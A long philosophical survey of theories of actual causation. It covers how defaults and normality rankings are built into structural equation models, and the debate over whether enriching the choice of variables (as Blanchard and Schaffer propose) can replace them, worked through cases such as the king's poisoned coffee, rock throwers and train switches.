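In the king example, the deviant values are poisoning, adding the antidote and dying. The network from antidote to death contains just those two variables. If the bodyguard leaves out the antidote, and the assassin still leaves out the poison, the king lives. The network is therefore self-contained, and because the king would have lived either way, the antidote did not cause his survival. The antidote does not cause his survival in the staged rescue either. Without the antidote there would have been no poison and no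 death, so that network is also self-contained, and survival does not depend on the antidote.

In the rock-throwing case, by contrast, the window still shatters if Suzy does not throw but Billy does, which is a deviant outcome from a default input. The network is therefore not self-contained, and Hitchcock's principle does not settle what caused the shattering. Defaults remove the wrong answer about the antidote, but Hitchcock relies on one of the more complex counterfactual theories, such as his own earlier test of routes, for a positive answer about the throws.

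Hitchcock calls dependence parasitic when the network is not self-contained. Suppose the assassin does poison the coffee and the bodyguard, who has an antidote, does nothing. The victim's death depends on both the poisoning and the inaction. The poisoning makes sense as an explanation by itself, but the bodyguard's inaction matters only because the assassin had already poisoned the coffee. Hitchcock does not say whether parasitic dependence is causation. He also doubts that his principle always holds, and claims only that people are strongly inclined to judge in line with it.

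### Gallow's defaults inside the model

Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018) makes default values part of the model. A model consists of exogenous variables, their values, endogenous variables, equations, and a specification of which values are default and which are deviant. Gallow wants a theory whose verdicts stay the same when we remove an inessential variable, such as an extra link in a chain, and argues that the theories of Hall's critics and contemporaries, including Hitchcock and Halpern, fail this test. Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory, describe Gallow's 2021 version as possibly the culmination of the counterfactual approach.

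On this theory, C caused E if there is a causal path between them. We assign each variable on the path a contrast, which is a value it might have had instead, and check three conditions:

- Each variable has its actual value rather than its contrast because the one before it does.
- C and E have deviant values, and their contrasts are defaults.
- If C or a later variable on the path also influences another variable on the path by a separate route, both of those variables have deviant values and default contrasts.

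How we test "because" in the first condition depends on which values are deviant and which are defaults. If both values are deviant and both contrasts are defaults, we use only the later variable's equation and keep its other inputs at their actual values. Otherwise, we use the whole model. The single-equation test is how the theory counts the assassin's poisoning as a cause of death in the backup story. Poisoning and death are both deviant, and if we keep the backup's inaction fixed in the equation for death, the victim would have lived without the assassin's poison.

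The third condition separates the seven-neuron networks. In the backup network, C makes B fire, B makes G fire, and G makes E fire. C also influences G through F, but C and G both fire, so the path is causal. In the short-circuit network, C makes B fire, B keeps G silent, and G's silence lets E fire, so the first two conditions hold. But the third fails, because C also influences G through F and G is at its default. Gallow explains that C may take away along one route what it provides along the other, which happens here.

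The causal claims about the king's survival and the staged rescue fail at an earlier step, because a causal path must end in a deviant value and being alive is a default. Gallow concedes that the theory is incomplete without an independent account of which values are defaults. For simple neurons, we need only assume that dormancy is the default. Other cases may need more than a division into default and deviant values. A heroic act and a crime both depart from what morality requires, but in opposite directions. Once someone's food contains poison, death may become the state that follows if nobody does anything.

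### Halpern's ranking

Halpern ranks whole situations rather than the values of single variables. A world, in his sense, is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Each world has a rank κ, which is a natural number or infinity, and a higher rank means a less normal world. He then adds a clause to AC2(a) in the Halpern–Pearl definition. The settings that make up the witness must hold in some world s for which

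κ(s) ≤ κ(actual world).

The clause comes from a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change exceptional features of the story rather than routine ones. Suppose a man leaves work at 5:30, as he always does, and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. He would have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic.

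Halpern shows how this helps with omissions. A hospital has 100 doctors, and doctor 1, who is assigned to Billy, forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated Billy, so under the equations alone, all 100 omissions are causes of Billy staying sick. Halpern gives rank 1 to a world where the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 to one where nobody does, as in the actual world, and rank 3 to one where a different doctor does. The clause allows the witness in which doctor 1 treats Billy and excludes those in which another doctor does, so only doctor 1's omission is a cause.

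In the bogus prevention case, Halpern gives rank 0 to worlds with nothing in the coffee, rank 1 to worlds with only the poison or only the antidote, and rank 2 to worlds with both. The actual world has rank 1 because the coffee contains only the antidote. The only witness for the antidote as a cause is the world in which the coffee contains only poison and the king dies, which also has rank 1. The clause admits this witness because its rank is no higher than the actual world's, so the antidote counts as a cause of the king's survival.

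Halpern says that the antidote is not a cause because the witness is less normal than the actual world, but the ranks he gives make the two worlds equally normal. Requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world would rule out this witness. Halpern considered that rule and rejected it because it gives the wrong result for elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5 and all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness is strictly more normal than what happened, so none of the six votes would be a cause of the win.

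We can instead change the ranks. Let the poison add p to a world's rank and the antidote add a. The actual world has rank a and the witness has rank p, so the clause rules out the witness exactly when p is greater than a. The last row of the table gives a ranking for a court where the bodyguard has standing orders to add the antidote, so leaving it out is abnormal.

| Ranking | Actual world (antidote only) | Witness (poison only) | Antidote a cause? |
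|---|---|---|---|
| each substance adds 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| poison adds 2, antidote adds 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| poison adds 1, antidote adds 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| poison adds 1, omitting the antidote adds 1 | 0 | 2 | no |

The second ranking is reasonable if we think poisoning a king is worse, or rarer, than giving him an antidote. The third would suit a court where poisonings are common and hardly anyone uses antidotes, if we care about frequency rather than morality.

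Adding a similar ranking doesn't change the verdict on the rock throwers. If each throw adds 1, the actual world has rank 2, and the witness, in which neither child throws, has rank 0. The clause admits the witness, and the rest of the definition works as before, so each throw is a cause. If Suzy's throw adds 2 instead, the ranks are 3 and 0, and the verdict is the same. The weights don't matter as long as throwing is abnormal, because the witness removes two abnormal acts and adds none. The king's witness removes the antidote but adds poison, so we have to weigh one against the other.

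So adding a ranking to the equations separates the two stories only if the poison ranks as more abnormal than the antidote, or the antidote is not abnormal at all. Neither the equations nor the mere idea that some states are more normal than others requires such a ranking.

The staged rescue needs yet another ranking. The coffee actually contains both poison and antidote, but in the witness world it contains only poison. If each substance adds something to the rank, the actual world has rank p + a and the witness has rank p, so the clause admits the witness whatever the weights are. Halpern argues instead that the friend is normally law-abiding and would not normally add poison if the assistant had not added the antidote. This excludes the witness only if poison alone is less normal than poison with antidote, even though it involves only one unusual substance.

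### Worlds that cannot be compared

*Graded Causation and Defaults* replaces the numbers with a partial ordering, in which two worlds can be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal and they are not equally normal. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest as a guideline that one world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical values. If some values are more typical and others less, the worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. A witness has to be at least as normal as the actual world, so a world that is incomparable with the actual one does not qualify.

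This solves bogus prevention without weights. Moving from the actual world to the witness removes the antidote, which is more typical, but adds poison, which is less typical. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's leaving out the poison is not a cause either, since it has the same witness. The rock throwers' witness qualifies because it makes both throws more typical. Halpern and Hitchcock count this as an advantage over Halpern's earlier ranking, which has to make the antidote-only world more normal than the poison-only world. They say that ordering "does not seem so natural", though it seems natural enough if we have morality in mind.

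The verdict still depends on which values are typical. Some readers objected that assassins typically do poison people. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. If we treated poisoning as typical for the assassin, the witness would be more normal than the actual world in both respects, and the antidote would again be a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This gives us a reason to bar the witness in the staged rescue, because in it the friend adds poison without waiting for the antidote, contrary to the equation P = A. But the witness in the backup story also breaks an equation, since the backup does nothing even though the assassin has not acted. This witness must be allowed if the assassin's poisoning is to be a cause.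 Halpern and Hitchcock treat the backup's inaction as typical because poisoning is wrong, illegal and unusual. So in the ordering, a broken equation has to count against the witness in the staged rescue, but a moral norm has to override the broken equation in the backup story.

A more general worry is that normal events can no longer be causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy are at a fairground stall where everyone is supposed to throw rocks at a pane of glass. Both throw and the glass breaks. The world in which neither throws is now less normal than the actual one, so it cannot serve as a witness, and neither throw caused the glass to break. The two throws together did not cause it either, since they would need the same witness. An anonymous referee raised this kind of objection, and Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations still represent how the outcome depends on typical events. In their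 view, actual causation is more selective, and part of its purpose is to pick out some factors over others. That is reasonable for oxygen and a forest fire, but it is harder to accept at the fairground, where it leaves the breaking of the glass with no cause in the model.

### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and its best witness is one for which no other witness is more normal. They predict that people will be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with the best witnesses of rival causes. In the pen experiment, the problem depends on both people's actions. The witness for the professor's action is a world where the professor follows the rule and the assistant takes a pen. This is more normal than the witness for the assistant's action, where the professor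 breaks the rule and the assistant takes nothing. The prediction therefore fits the higher rating for the professor.

The same idea roughly captures a legal doctrine. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law counts Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Halpern and Hitchcock think different people's conduct can be compared in this case because the law itself ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. They treat malice as less typical than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as less typical than Bob's carelessness. Anne's negligence is therefore the better cause when Bob is careless, and Bob's malice is the better cause when he is malicious. Even then, the theory departs from the law by still counting her negligence as a cause, though a worse one.

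They also apply the ordering to the neighbour who left the flowers unwatered in hot weather. If not acting is always more normal than acting, the world with watering is less normal than the actual one, and the neighbour's omission is not a cause. If watering is just as normal as not watering, the omission is a cause, though the heat may be a better cause because cool weather may provide a more normal witness. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, the promise can make watering the normal thing to do, which makes the omission a cause.

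Halpern and Hitchcock intend this flexibility, but they do not think all orderings are equally good. They compare choosing an ordering to arguing a legal case, in which someone who says that a defendant caused harm has to defend the norms behind the claim. Critics suspect that philosophers instead choose the ordering that gives the verdict they already wanted.

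## Are defaults ad hoc?

A part of a theory is ad hoc if all it does is protect the theory from counterexamples. Philosophers added defaults to structural equations after Hiddleston and Hall had found counterexamples, so it is natural to suspect that defaults are ad hoc. This suspicion applies less to theories that also use defaults for other purposes. Gallow, for instance, uses them to say which sequences of consequences are causal processes. We may be able to trace a sequence of consequences from the Cuban missile crisis to the Cold War staying cold, but this alone doesn't show that the crisis prevented a war. Philosophers who use defaults still have to say which states are the defaults, and most of the criticism concerns how they do it.

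### A free parameter

Blanchard and Schaffer think defaults come close to being a free parameter, a quantity that a theory leaves open so that people can adjust it to fit the data. The rest of a causal model is tightly constrained. For example, once we have chosen variables for the rock throwers, the facts determine the equation, since it isn't up to us whether the window breaks when only Billy throws. Nothing similar seems to determine how normal it is for Billy to throw. A theorist who can choose how normal it is has, in Blanchard and Schaffer's words, "leeway to hand-write the result she wants".

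Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, concede much of this. They say that normality "exacerbates the problem" of defending a model, because a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. If we give the actual world of the rock throwers rank 0 and every other world rank 1, no witness qualifies, so nothing in the model counts as a cause of the window shattering.

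But this freedom is mostly freedom to remove causes. A ranking can exclude witnesses but never supplies new ones, so it cannot make a single event a cause if the equations alone rule that out. For example, no ranking makes Billy's throw a cause in late preemption.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the choice of variables is also partly subjective, and that people can still criticise a bad choice rationally. They think the same is true of norms, and their best examples come from the law. Suppose a seat belt breaks in a crash and the passenger dies. If the belt was weaker than the law requires, we can call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard but broke under extreme force, we blame the circumstances of the crash instead. In cases like this, the legislature set the norm before the accident, so nobody can have chosen it to get a particular verdict.

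The comparison with variables is less convincing where there is no written norm. A bad choice of variables often leads to false predictions about interventions. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a camper who will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May, and who will start a forest fire if he goes. If we use one variable for fires in both months, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would make him go camping in early June, so we can tell that something is wrong with the model. A bad ranking doesn't change the equations, so it leads to no false predictions of this kind. We can detect it only from the verdicts about causes, which the ranking was meant to provide.

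In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock want a framework that can represent many different causal judgments. They say they are not trying to settle which norms affect those judgments or which ones should. The freedom to choose a ranking is useful for that purpose. But a framework that can represent any pattern of denials does not explain why nearly everyone denies that the antidote saved the king. To explain that, they need a reason to expect people to share a particular ranking.

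Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, defends the view that causal claims depend on what is normal, yet considers this the most successful of Blanchard and Schaffer's arguments against it. Bebb doesn't accept that such theories are unfalsifiable, but thinks their defenders have done very little to show that they can be tested, because they rely on normality without saying what it is.

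### Defaults as a record of disagreement

In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer gives a different reason for wanting this flexibility. Halpern and Hitchcock had said that people who share a causal model can still disagree about causes, as they do about the unwatered flowers. Their explanation was that people who deny that omissions are causes always treat not acting as more normal than acting.

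Fischer doubts that this describes anyone's view. People breathe more often than not, and the law sometimes requires us to help a person in danger, so it is implausible that not acting is always more normal than acting. Michael Moore's claim that omissions are not causes is about metaphysics and has little to do with what is normal. Someone who refused to take an omission seriously might also leave it out of the model, and then the two sides would not share a model.

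Fischer therefore argues for defaults from how people ought to represent their disagreements. The main example is the rescue of refugees crossing the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, reported that rescue ships near the Libyan coast encouraged smugglers to send more people in worse boats, and linked this to the rise in deaths between 2015 and 2016. We can represent the claim with three variables: the presence of rescue ships, the number and riskiness of crossings, and deaths. Rescue ships reduce deaths directly but also increase them by encouraging more and riskier crossings, and on one reading of the report the increase is larger.

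Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, disputed the link between rescue ships and crossings and pointed to other influences, including the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. This part of the dispute is about what would happen under different conditions, but the two sides also differ over what to treat as the default. Forensic Oceanography described the private missions as a replacement for state rescues that the EU had cut back at the end of 2014, which makes rescue the default. Someone else might regard the absence of rescue ships as the default and their arrival as the change that needs explaining.

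Blanchard and Schaffer would instead adjust the model by leaving out possibilities that we aren't willing to take seriously. Fischer objects that this would hide what the parties disagree about. Suppose one side's model has no variable for legal routes into Europe. That side might think that opening such routes would not change how many people risk the crossing, which is a factual claim that evidence could refute. Or they might think that opening them is politically or morally out of the question. The model is the same either way. If both sides have to include the variable, they must state their factual view in the equations and can state their normative view in the defaults.

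Fischer also finds a tension in Blanchard and Schaffer's position. They object that defaults are unclear and reflect biases, but deciding which possibilities to take seriously seems to involve the same judgments about what is normal. Moving these judgments into the choice of variables lets them affect the whole model.

This is a good argument for recording norms separately from equations, but a weaker one for making norms part of the definition of a cause. Two sides could share a model and each attach a list of the changes they are willing to consider, without claiming that the list determines what caused the deaths. The argument also doesn't help with the king's coffee, where there is little disagreement to represent. Fischer grants that Blanchard and Schaffer are right about isomorphic cases.

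### Reading the ranking off the verdict

Nappo (2016) argues in *Causal Models and Default* that theorists can often choose a ranking only by starting from the verdict they want. A train reaches an automatic switch that sends it along a mountain line or a sea line, each with a probability of 50%. The sea line is blocked, but the switch happens to send the train along the mountain line, and it arrives. It seems clear that the switch's position was a cause of the arrival. Yet neither position is more frequent than the other, neither breaks a rule, and the switch is not supposed to favour either. Nappo concludes that we can only "reverse-engineer" a ranking from the causal judgment we already have.

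Halpern's rule can handle this because it allows a witness exactly as normal as the actual world. If nothing favours one line over the other, we can decide to treat the two switch positions as equally normal before we ask what caused what. To test this policy, let S = 1 if the switch selects the mountain line, B = 1 if the sea line is blocked, and T = 1 if the train arrives. Then T = max(S, 1 − B). Suppose a blocked line adds 1 to a world's rank and the switch's position adds nothing. The table compares Nappo's story with one in which both lines are clear.

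| Sea line | Actual world | Rank | Witness | Rank | Is the switch's position a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | mountain line, sea line blocked | 1 | train sent to blocked sea line | 1 | yes |
| clear | mountain line, sea line clear | 0 | train sent to blocked sea line | 1 | no |

The same ranking gives both answers, and both seem right. When both lines are clear, the train would have arrived whichever way it went, and Hall and others deny that the switch's position caused the arrival. It would count as a cause under the equations alone, because the arrival would depend on it if the sea line were blocked. The ranking rules out that possibility because blocked lines are unusual, which we knew before considering the switch.

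Nappo anticipates an appeal to the normality of whole worlds and replies that, because trains usually arrive, a world in which this one doesn't is less normal than the actual world and cannot be a witness. But Halpern's clause requires only that the witness's settings hold in some sufficiently normal world. A world where the switch selects the sea line and the train still arrives would meet this requirement, even though it violates the equation for T.

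The objection has more force against the partial ordering in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, which compares complete worlds, including the outcome. Its verdict depends on what counts as typical for the train. If T typically follows its equation, a world where the train goes down a blocked line is no less typical because the train fails to arrive, and the switch's position is a cause. If trains typically arrive, the switch's position is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow their equations, but they allow exceptions, so a theorist could easily decide whether to make one based on the verdict they already think is right.

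In Nappo's second example, a train going at 250 km/h meets a red light and has to stop. At 225 km/h it would not have met the red light. The speed was a cause of the stop, although neither speed seems to be the default. Treating the two speeds as equally normal works here too.

This solution is not available to every theory. Gallow's theory of causal paths requires a cause to have a deviant value and a default contrast. To count the switch's position as a cause of the arrival, we would have to call the mountain line deviant and the sea line default, and our only apparent reason would be that we want that verdict. Nappo's charge seems right against this kind of theory.

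### When norms conflict

Treating two values as equally normal makes sense when no norm distinguishes them, but it is harder to justify when different norms favor different values. In another of Nappo's cases, the switch sends the train to the mountain line, which is blocked this time. Engineers activate a safety system that clears the block just in time, and the train arrives. Activating the system was clearly a cause of the arrival.

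If we judge normality by frequency, the witness in which the engineers do nothing is more normal than what happened, because activating the system is unusual, so the activation counts as a cause. It does not count if we judge normality by duty, because the engineers are supposed to clear blocked lines, which makes the witness less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm but give no rule for weighing them against each other.

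There is no neutral way to leave the conflict unresolved, because the two ways of declining to rank the worlds give opposite verdicts. We could call the worlds incomparable, since each is more normal in one respect. An incomparable world cannot be a witness in the partial ordering, so the activation would not be a cause. If we instead called the worlds equally normal, the activation would be a cause.

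Nappo adds that if people's causal judgments depended on such rankings, they should change when we emphasise a different norm. Suppose the engineers distrust their daily reports and activate the system every day as a precaution. Activating it is now both routine and part of their job, but on the day the line really is blocked, the activation still seems to be a cause of the train's arrival. This example relies on intuition, and the experiments on the missing pens show that norms do affect some causal judgments. So it counts only against a theory on which normality always matters.

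Experiments have also tested norms against each other, and the results fit the theory poorly. Bebb reports that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose added information about frequency to the story of the pens. Telling people what professors or assistants in general usually did made no difference. When people were told what the particular person usually did, they were more inclined to call an action a cause if it was typical of that person. A theory on which abnormal actions make better causes would lead us to expect the opposite.

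The problem is more acute for numerical theories. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe measure the strength of a cause using probabilities that reflect how normal events are. Bebb points out that it is unclear what probability to give an immoral act, whether a worse act should get a lower one, or how to handle a person who always behaves immorally.

Bebb's own response is to argue that "normal" expresses a single notion, which both descriptive and prescriptive considerations help to shape. The usual view is that the word means one thing in "it is normal for it to rain in the Amazon" and another in "it is not normal to lie to your partner". The first sentence seems to be about frequency and could not be refuted by a moral argument, while the second could be true even if most people lied to their partners. If the word is ambiguous, a theorist can switch meanings whenever one of them gives the wrong verdict.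 A single notion would rule that out, but the theorist would still have to explain how the considerations combine, and the theory would have to fit results like those of Sytsma, Livengood and Rose.

### Bias or part of the concept?

Even if norms reliably influence what people say about causes, it doesn't follow that a theory of causation should mention norms. People who have just seen a photograph of a car crash tend to overestimate the chance of one. Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed such errors to the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Nobody concludes that probability theory should include a term for how easily events come to mind. In a 2015 draft that Nappo quotes, Blanchard and Schaffer argue that building defaults into a theory of causation would be the same sort of mistake.

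They hold that causal claims involve contrasts, in which one event rather than some alternative caused one outcome rather than another. To judge such a claim, we choose an alternative to the supposed cause and ask whether the outcome would then have been different. The bias affects which alternative we choose. A deviant event makes us think of the normal thing that could have happened instead, while a normal event tends not to make us think of alternatives. So when people read about the pens, they readily imagine the professor not taking one, but are less likely to imagine the same of the assistant. On this view, it is equally true that the professor and the assistant each caused the problem by taking a pen, but people overlook the assistant's part.

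Blanchard and Schaffer defend this explanation mainly on the grounds that it is general. Availability affects judgments of probability and frequency as well as causation, so one feature of human thinking could explain all these effects. If we instead built norms into the concept of causation, we would seem to need a similar account of each of the other concepts, and their similar responses to norms would be a coincidence.

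Bebb replies that the explanation doesn't fit the experiment. Participants rated two statements, one about the professor and one about the assistant, so they didn't have to come up with a cause themselves. Anyone considering whether the assistant's taking a pen caused the problem can easily imagine the assistant not taking one, in which case there would obviously have been a pen left. If the bias only made this alternative slower to come to mind, we might expect participants to agree less strongly with the statement about the assistant, but on the whole they disagreed with it.

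People may have compared the two statements and endorsed only the better one. Bebb answers this with an experiment by Clarke and colleagues (2015) that used a similar story but showed each participant only one statement. People still tended to agree that the abnormal event was a cause and did not agree that the normal one was. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the availability explanation, though not against every kind of bias. For instance, people might hear "caused the problem" as an accusation.

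Bebb also argues that it would be no coincidence if several concepts depended on availability. We use judgments of both probability and causation to make decisions, often quickly, so we should expect both to depend on what comes to mind easily. This reply seems weaker, because it explains why people in a hurry judge by availability without showing that their judgments are correct. The people who saw the photograph of the crash also judged by availability, and they were wrong.

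A better test would ask the same people both what would have happened otherwise and what caused the outcome. Suppose someone agrees that the problem would not have occurred if the assistant had not taken a pen, but still denies that the assistant caused it. That person must have thought of the alternative. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, designed an experiment that asks people for both types of judgment. If people stopped denying causation once they had considered the alternative, that would support Blanchard and Schaffer. If they continued to deny it, availability would be a poor explanation.

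If abnormal events seem more causal because they stand out, they should seem so whether an outcome needed both events or only one. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe predicted that in cases of overdetermination, where either event would have been enough, people would instead judge the more normal one to be more causal. Bebb reports that their experiment confirmed this. The result is hard to explain by salience alone. It doesn't support Halpern and Hitchcock's grading of causes either, which gives no reason to prefer one overdetermining event to the other because both share the witness in which neither happens.

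Some researchers argue that these patterns should not count as errors because they are useful. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that we look for causes to find good places to intervene. It is easier to prevent short circuits than to remove oxygen from a building, so it makes sense to call the short circuit the cause of a fire. Quillien (2020) describes a related proposal, that the mind is well designed to find causes that would reliably produce an outcome across many background conditions. But these patterns could be useful and still be errors, just as the availability heuristic is usually useful but sometimes gives false answers.

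The crash example is so clear because we can count crashes. This gives us a standard for judging probabilities that does not depend on anyone's intuitions, and we can show that people depart from it. We have no comparable record of what caused what. *Following the FAD* describes a tradition that judges theories of actual causation by how well they agree with ordinary people's causal claims, and theories with defaults do better by that measure than purely structural ones. Blanchard and Schaffer would object that this measure counts people's biases as evidence. But to call a judgment biased, they need another standard of correctness, and they use their own norm-free theory. Their charge is therefore only as strong as the case that such a theory can handle the king's coffee and the staged rescue without defaults.

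## Choosing better variables instead

Blanchard and Schaffer think a theory without defaults can explain why the antidote did not save the king. They keep the structural equations and use Hitchcock's weaker route test to identify causes, but deny that we may apply it to every accurate model. On their view, the equation Z = max(X, Y) describes the king's coffee correctly but leaves out something that matters to what caused what.

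They count one event as a cause of another if the recipe gives that result in at least one apt model, meaning a model that is both accurate and suitable for finding causes. The antidote passes this test in the three-variable model, so they have to show that this model is not apt, as well as find a better one in which the antidote fails.

### Rules for an apt model

Blanchard and Schaffer use rules for choosing variables that others had already proposed, so they can say they are adding nothing new to the theory.

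| Rule | What it requires | A model that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive values | no two values of one variable can hold together | one variable has the values "Suzy throws" and "Suzy throws hard" |
| Exhaustive values | the values cover every way things could have gone | Suzy might have thrown a brick, but the only values are "throws a rock" and "throws nothing" |
| Distinct events | different variables stand for events that are logically and conceptually independent, and neither is part of the other | Suzy's throw and the swing of her arm have separate variables |
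| Serious possibilities | no variable has a value that we are unwilling to take seriously | a variable covers whether the Queen of England waters a stranger's flowers |
| Essential structure | the model includes enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation | a model of the king's coffee has no variable for what the antidote does to the poison |
| Stability | adding more variables does not overturn the verdicts | a model of late preemption has no variable for whether Billy's rock hits |

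McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, reports that everyone in this debate accepts the rules about exclusive values, exhaustive values and distinct events. But these rules leave room for choice. Suppose a lever sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the station. If there could have been only one train, the two tracks could not both have been occupied, so "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" are not distinct events, and one variable has to cover both. The train arrives whatever value that variable takes, so flipping the lever did not cause the arrival.

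If there could have been a second train, each track can have its own variable. We can then keep the left track empty, as it actually was, and suppose nobody flipped the lever. The right track is empty too, so no train arrives, and flipping the lever counts as a cause. A second train is logically possible, yet most people would say the lever did not cause the arrival. McDonald suggests we can apply the rules only after settling which features of a situation could have been different.

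### Adding what happens in the coffee

In the three-variable model of the king's coffee, X = 1 means that the assassin leaves out the poison, Y = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and Z = 1 that the king survives. Blanchard and Schaffer keep these variables and add a fourth, N, which equals 1 if the antidote neutralises poison in the coffee. Neutralisation requires both substances, and the king survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it.

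- N = min(1 − X, Y)
- Z = max(X, N)

| X | Y | N | Z | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no poison, antidote has nothing to neutralise, king survives (actual) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | neither substance, king survives |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | antidote neutralises poison, king survives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | poison alone, king dies |

The columns for X, Y and Z are the same as in the smaller model, so the king survives in the same cases in both models. We can now test whether the antidote caused his survival.

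1. Y appears only in the equation for N, and N appears only in the equation for Z. The only route from the antidote to survival therefore runs from Y through N to Z, and X is the only variable off the route.
2. Hold X at its actual value of 1 and change Y to 0. N is still 0 and Z is still 1, so the route is not active.
3. The weaker test also lets us set X to 0, provided that N and Z keep their actual values while the antidote is in the coffee. But if there is poison as well as antidote, N changes from 0 to 1. The proviso rules this setting out.

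X has no other values to try, so the antidote is not a cause. The smaller model allowed the setting in step 3 because Z was the only variable on the route after Y, and the king survives whether or not there is poison for the antidote to neutralise. Adding N distinguishes surviving because the coffee was harmless from surviving because the antidote worked.

Under the same equations, the antidote counts as a cause when it should. If the assassin poisons the coffee, the actual values are X = 0, Y = 1, N = 1 and Z = 1. Removing the antidote would then change N to 0, and the king would die. McDonald argues that this answers Hall's general worry about safeguards. A neighbourhood patrol that stops a burglar causes a family to sleep peacefully, but a patrol on a night when nobody attempts a burglary does not. A variable for whether the patrol actually stops a burglary distinguishes the two nights,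 just as N distinguishes the poisoned coffee from the unpoisoned coffee.

The result does not depend on Hitchcock's test. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, the witness with poison and no antidote now fails AC2(b), because if we put the antidote back but restore N to 0, the king still dies. Under the 2015 revision, the antidote is no longer part of a cause. The king dies if we hold N at 0 and add poison, so the assassin's leaving out the poison is now a cause by itself, and the joint cause from the smaller model is no longer minimal.

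Some people may find this verdict about the assassin surprising, because the antidote would have saved the king even if she had used the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock reach the opposite verdict with their partial ordering, on which her leaving out the poison is not a cause. The two approaches do agree about the antidote.

### A better match

The enriched model is still isomorphic to a model of late preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the window and Billy's flies through the empty frame a moment later. The earlier model of that story had a variable S for whether Suzy's rock hits, with S = X. Replacing S with X gives B = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, B), which are the equations for the king's coffee with B instead of N.

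| Variable | Late preemption | King's coffee | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Suzy throws | assassin leaves out the poison | 1 |
| Y | Billy throws | bodyguard adds the antidote | 1 |
| B or N | Billy's rock hits the window | antidote neutralises poison | 0 |
| Z | window shatters | king survives | 1 |

This isomorphism causes no trouble because people judge Billy's throw and the antidote the same way. Billy threw a rock that never hit the window, and the bodyguard added an antidote that never neutralised anything.

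Late preemption also provides the best argument for Blanchard and Schaffer's approach. As McDonald points out, the small model Z = max(X, Y) is accurate for late preemption too, because the window would have shattered if either child had thrown and stayed intact if neither had. If we apply the route test to this model, Billy's late throw counts as a cause, which is plainly wrong. The standard response is to add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, not to ask which states are defaults. Anyone who accepts that response has a reason to treat the king's coffee the same way.

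In the original story, where both rocks arrive together, adding the same variable, B, still leaves Billy's throw a cause. His rock hits whenever he throws it, whatever Suzy does, so the equation is B = Y.

### The gardener and the queen

Some flowers die because nobody waters them. Let G = 1 if the gardener waters them, Q = 1 if the Queen of England does, and F = 1 if they live. Then F = max(G, Q), and all three variables are actually 0. Changing either G or Q to 1 would save the flowers, so both omissions pass even the simple dependence test. Yet people blame the gardener and not the queen.

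The flowers depend on both omissions, so enriching the model would not help. Blanchard and Schaffer instead remove Q. They say that we readily imagine the gardener watering the flowers but "just can't imagine the queen stooping to the ..." (quoted in Fischer). The rule about serious possibilities therefore excludes any variable for the queen watering them. That leaves F = G, so only the gardener's omission is a cause.

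Hitchcock used a similar rule in another case, to exclude the possibility of a boulder hanging in mid-air without having fallen. But which possibilities people take seriously depends on what they believe about duties and habits. Fischer imagines someone with the odd view that the queen is in charge of the flowers and the gardener is not supposed to water them. That person would keep Q, remove G, and conclude that only the queen's omission killed the flowers, even though neither their model nor the usual one has a false equation.

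The queen is also an unusually easy case because the alternative is absurd. In Halpern's hospital example, one doctor forgets to treat Billy and 99 others could have done so. It is not absurd to imagine one of the others treating him. If we take that possibility seriously, all 100 omissions are causes. If we don't, the reason seems to be that treating Billy was someone else's job, and Blanchard and Schaffer wanted to keep that sort of norm out of the theory. The rule therefore replaces defaults less convincingly than the neutralisation variable does.

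### What counts as essential?

The king's coffee example relies on the idea of essential structure, not on judgments about what to take seriously. Blanchard and Schaffer do not define essential structure. In a passage McDonald quotes, they call it "the vague idea of 'don't use impoverished models'" and say that a theory needs some constraint of this kind.

Without a definition of "essential", their position is open to the charge they brought against defaults, because a theorist can keep adding variables until the verdict looks right and then call the last one essential. Nappo notes how much freedom theorists have in choosing variables. For instance, if we model the original rock throwers without a variable for Billy's throw, his throw cannot be a cause of anything. Nappo also finds no account of what makes a choice of variables natural, though writers often appeal to the "most natural" one.

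Unlike a normality ranking, a variable such as N can be tested, because we can mix an antidote with poison and see what happens. But this test shows only that N belongs in an accurate model. The smaller model was also accurate, so we still need a reason to disqualify it.

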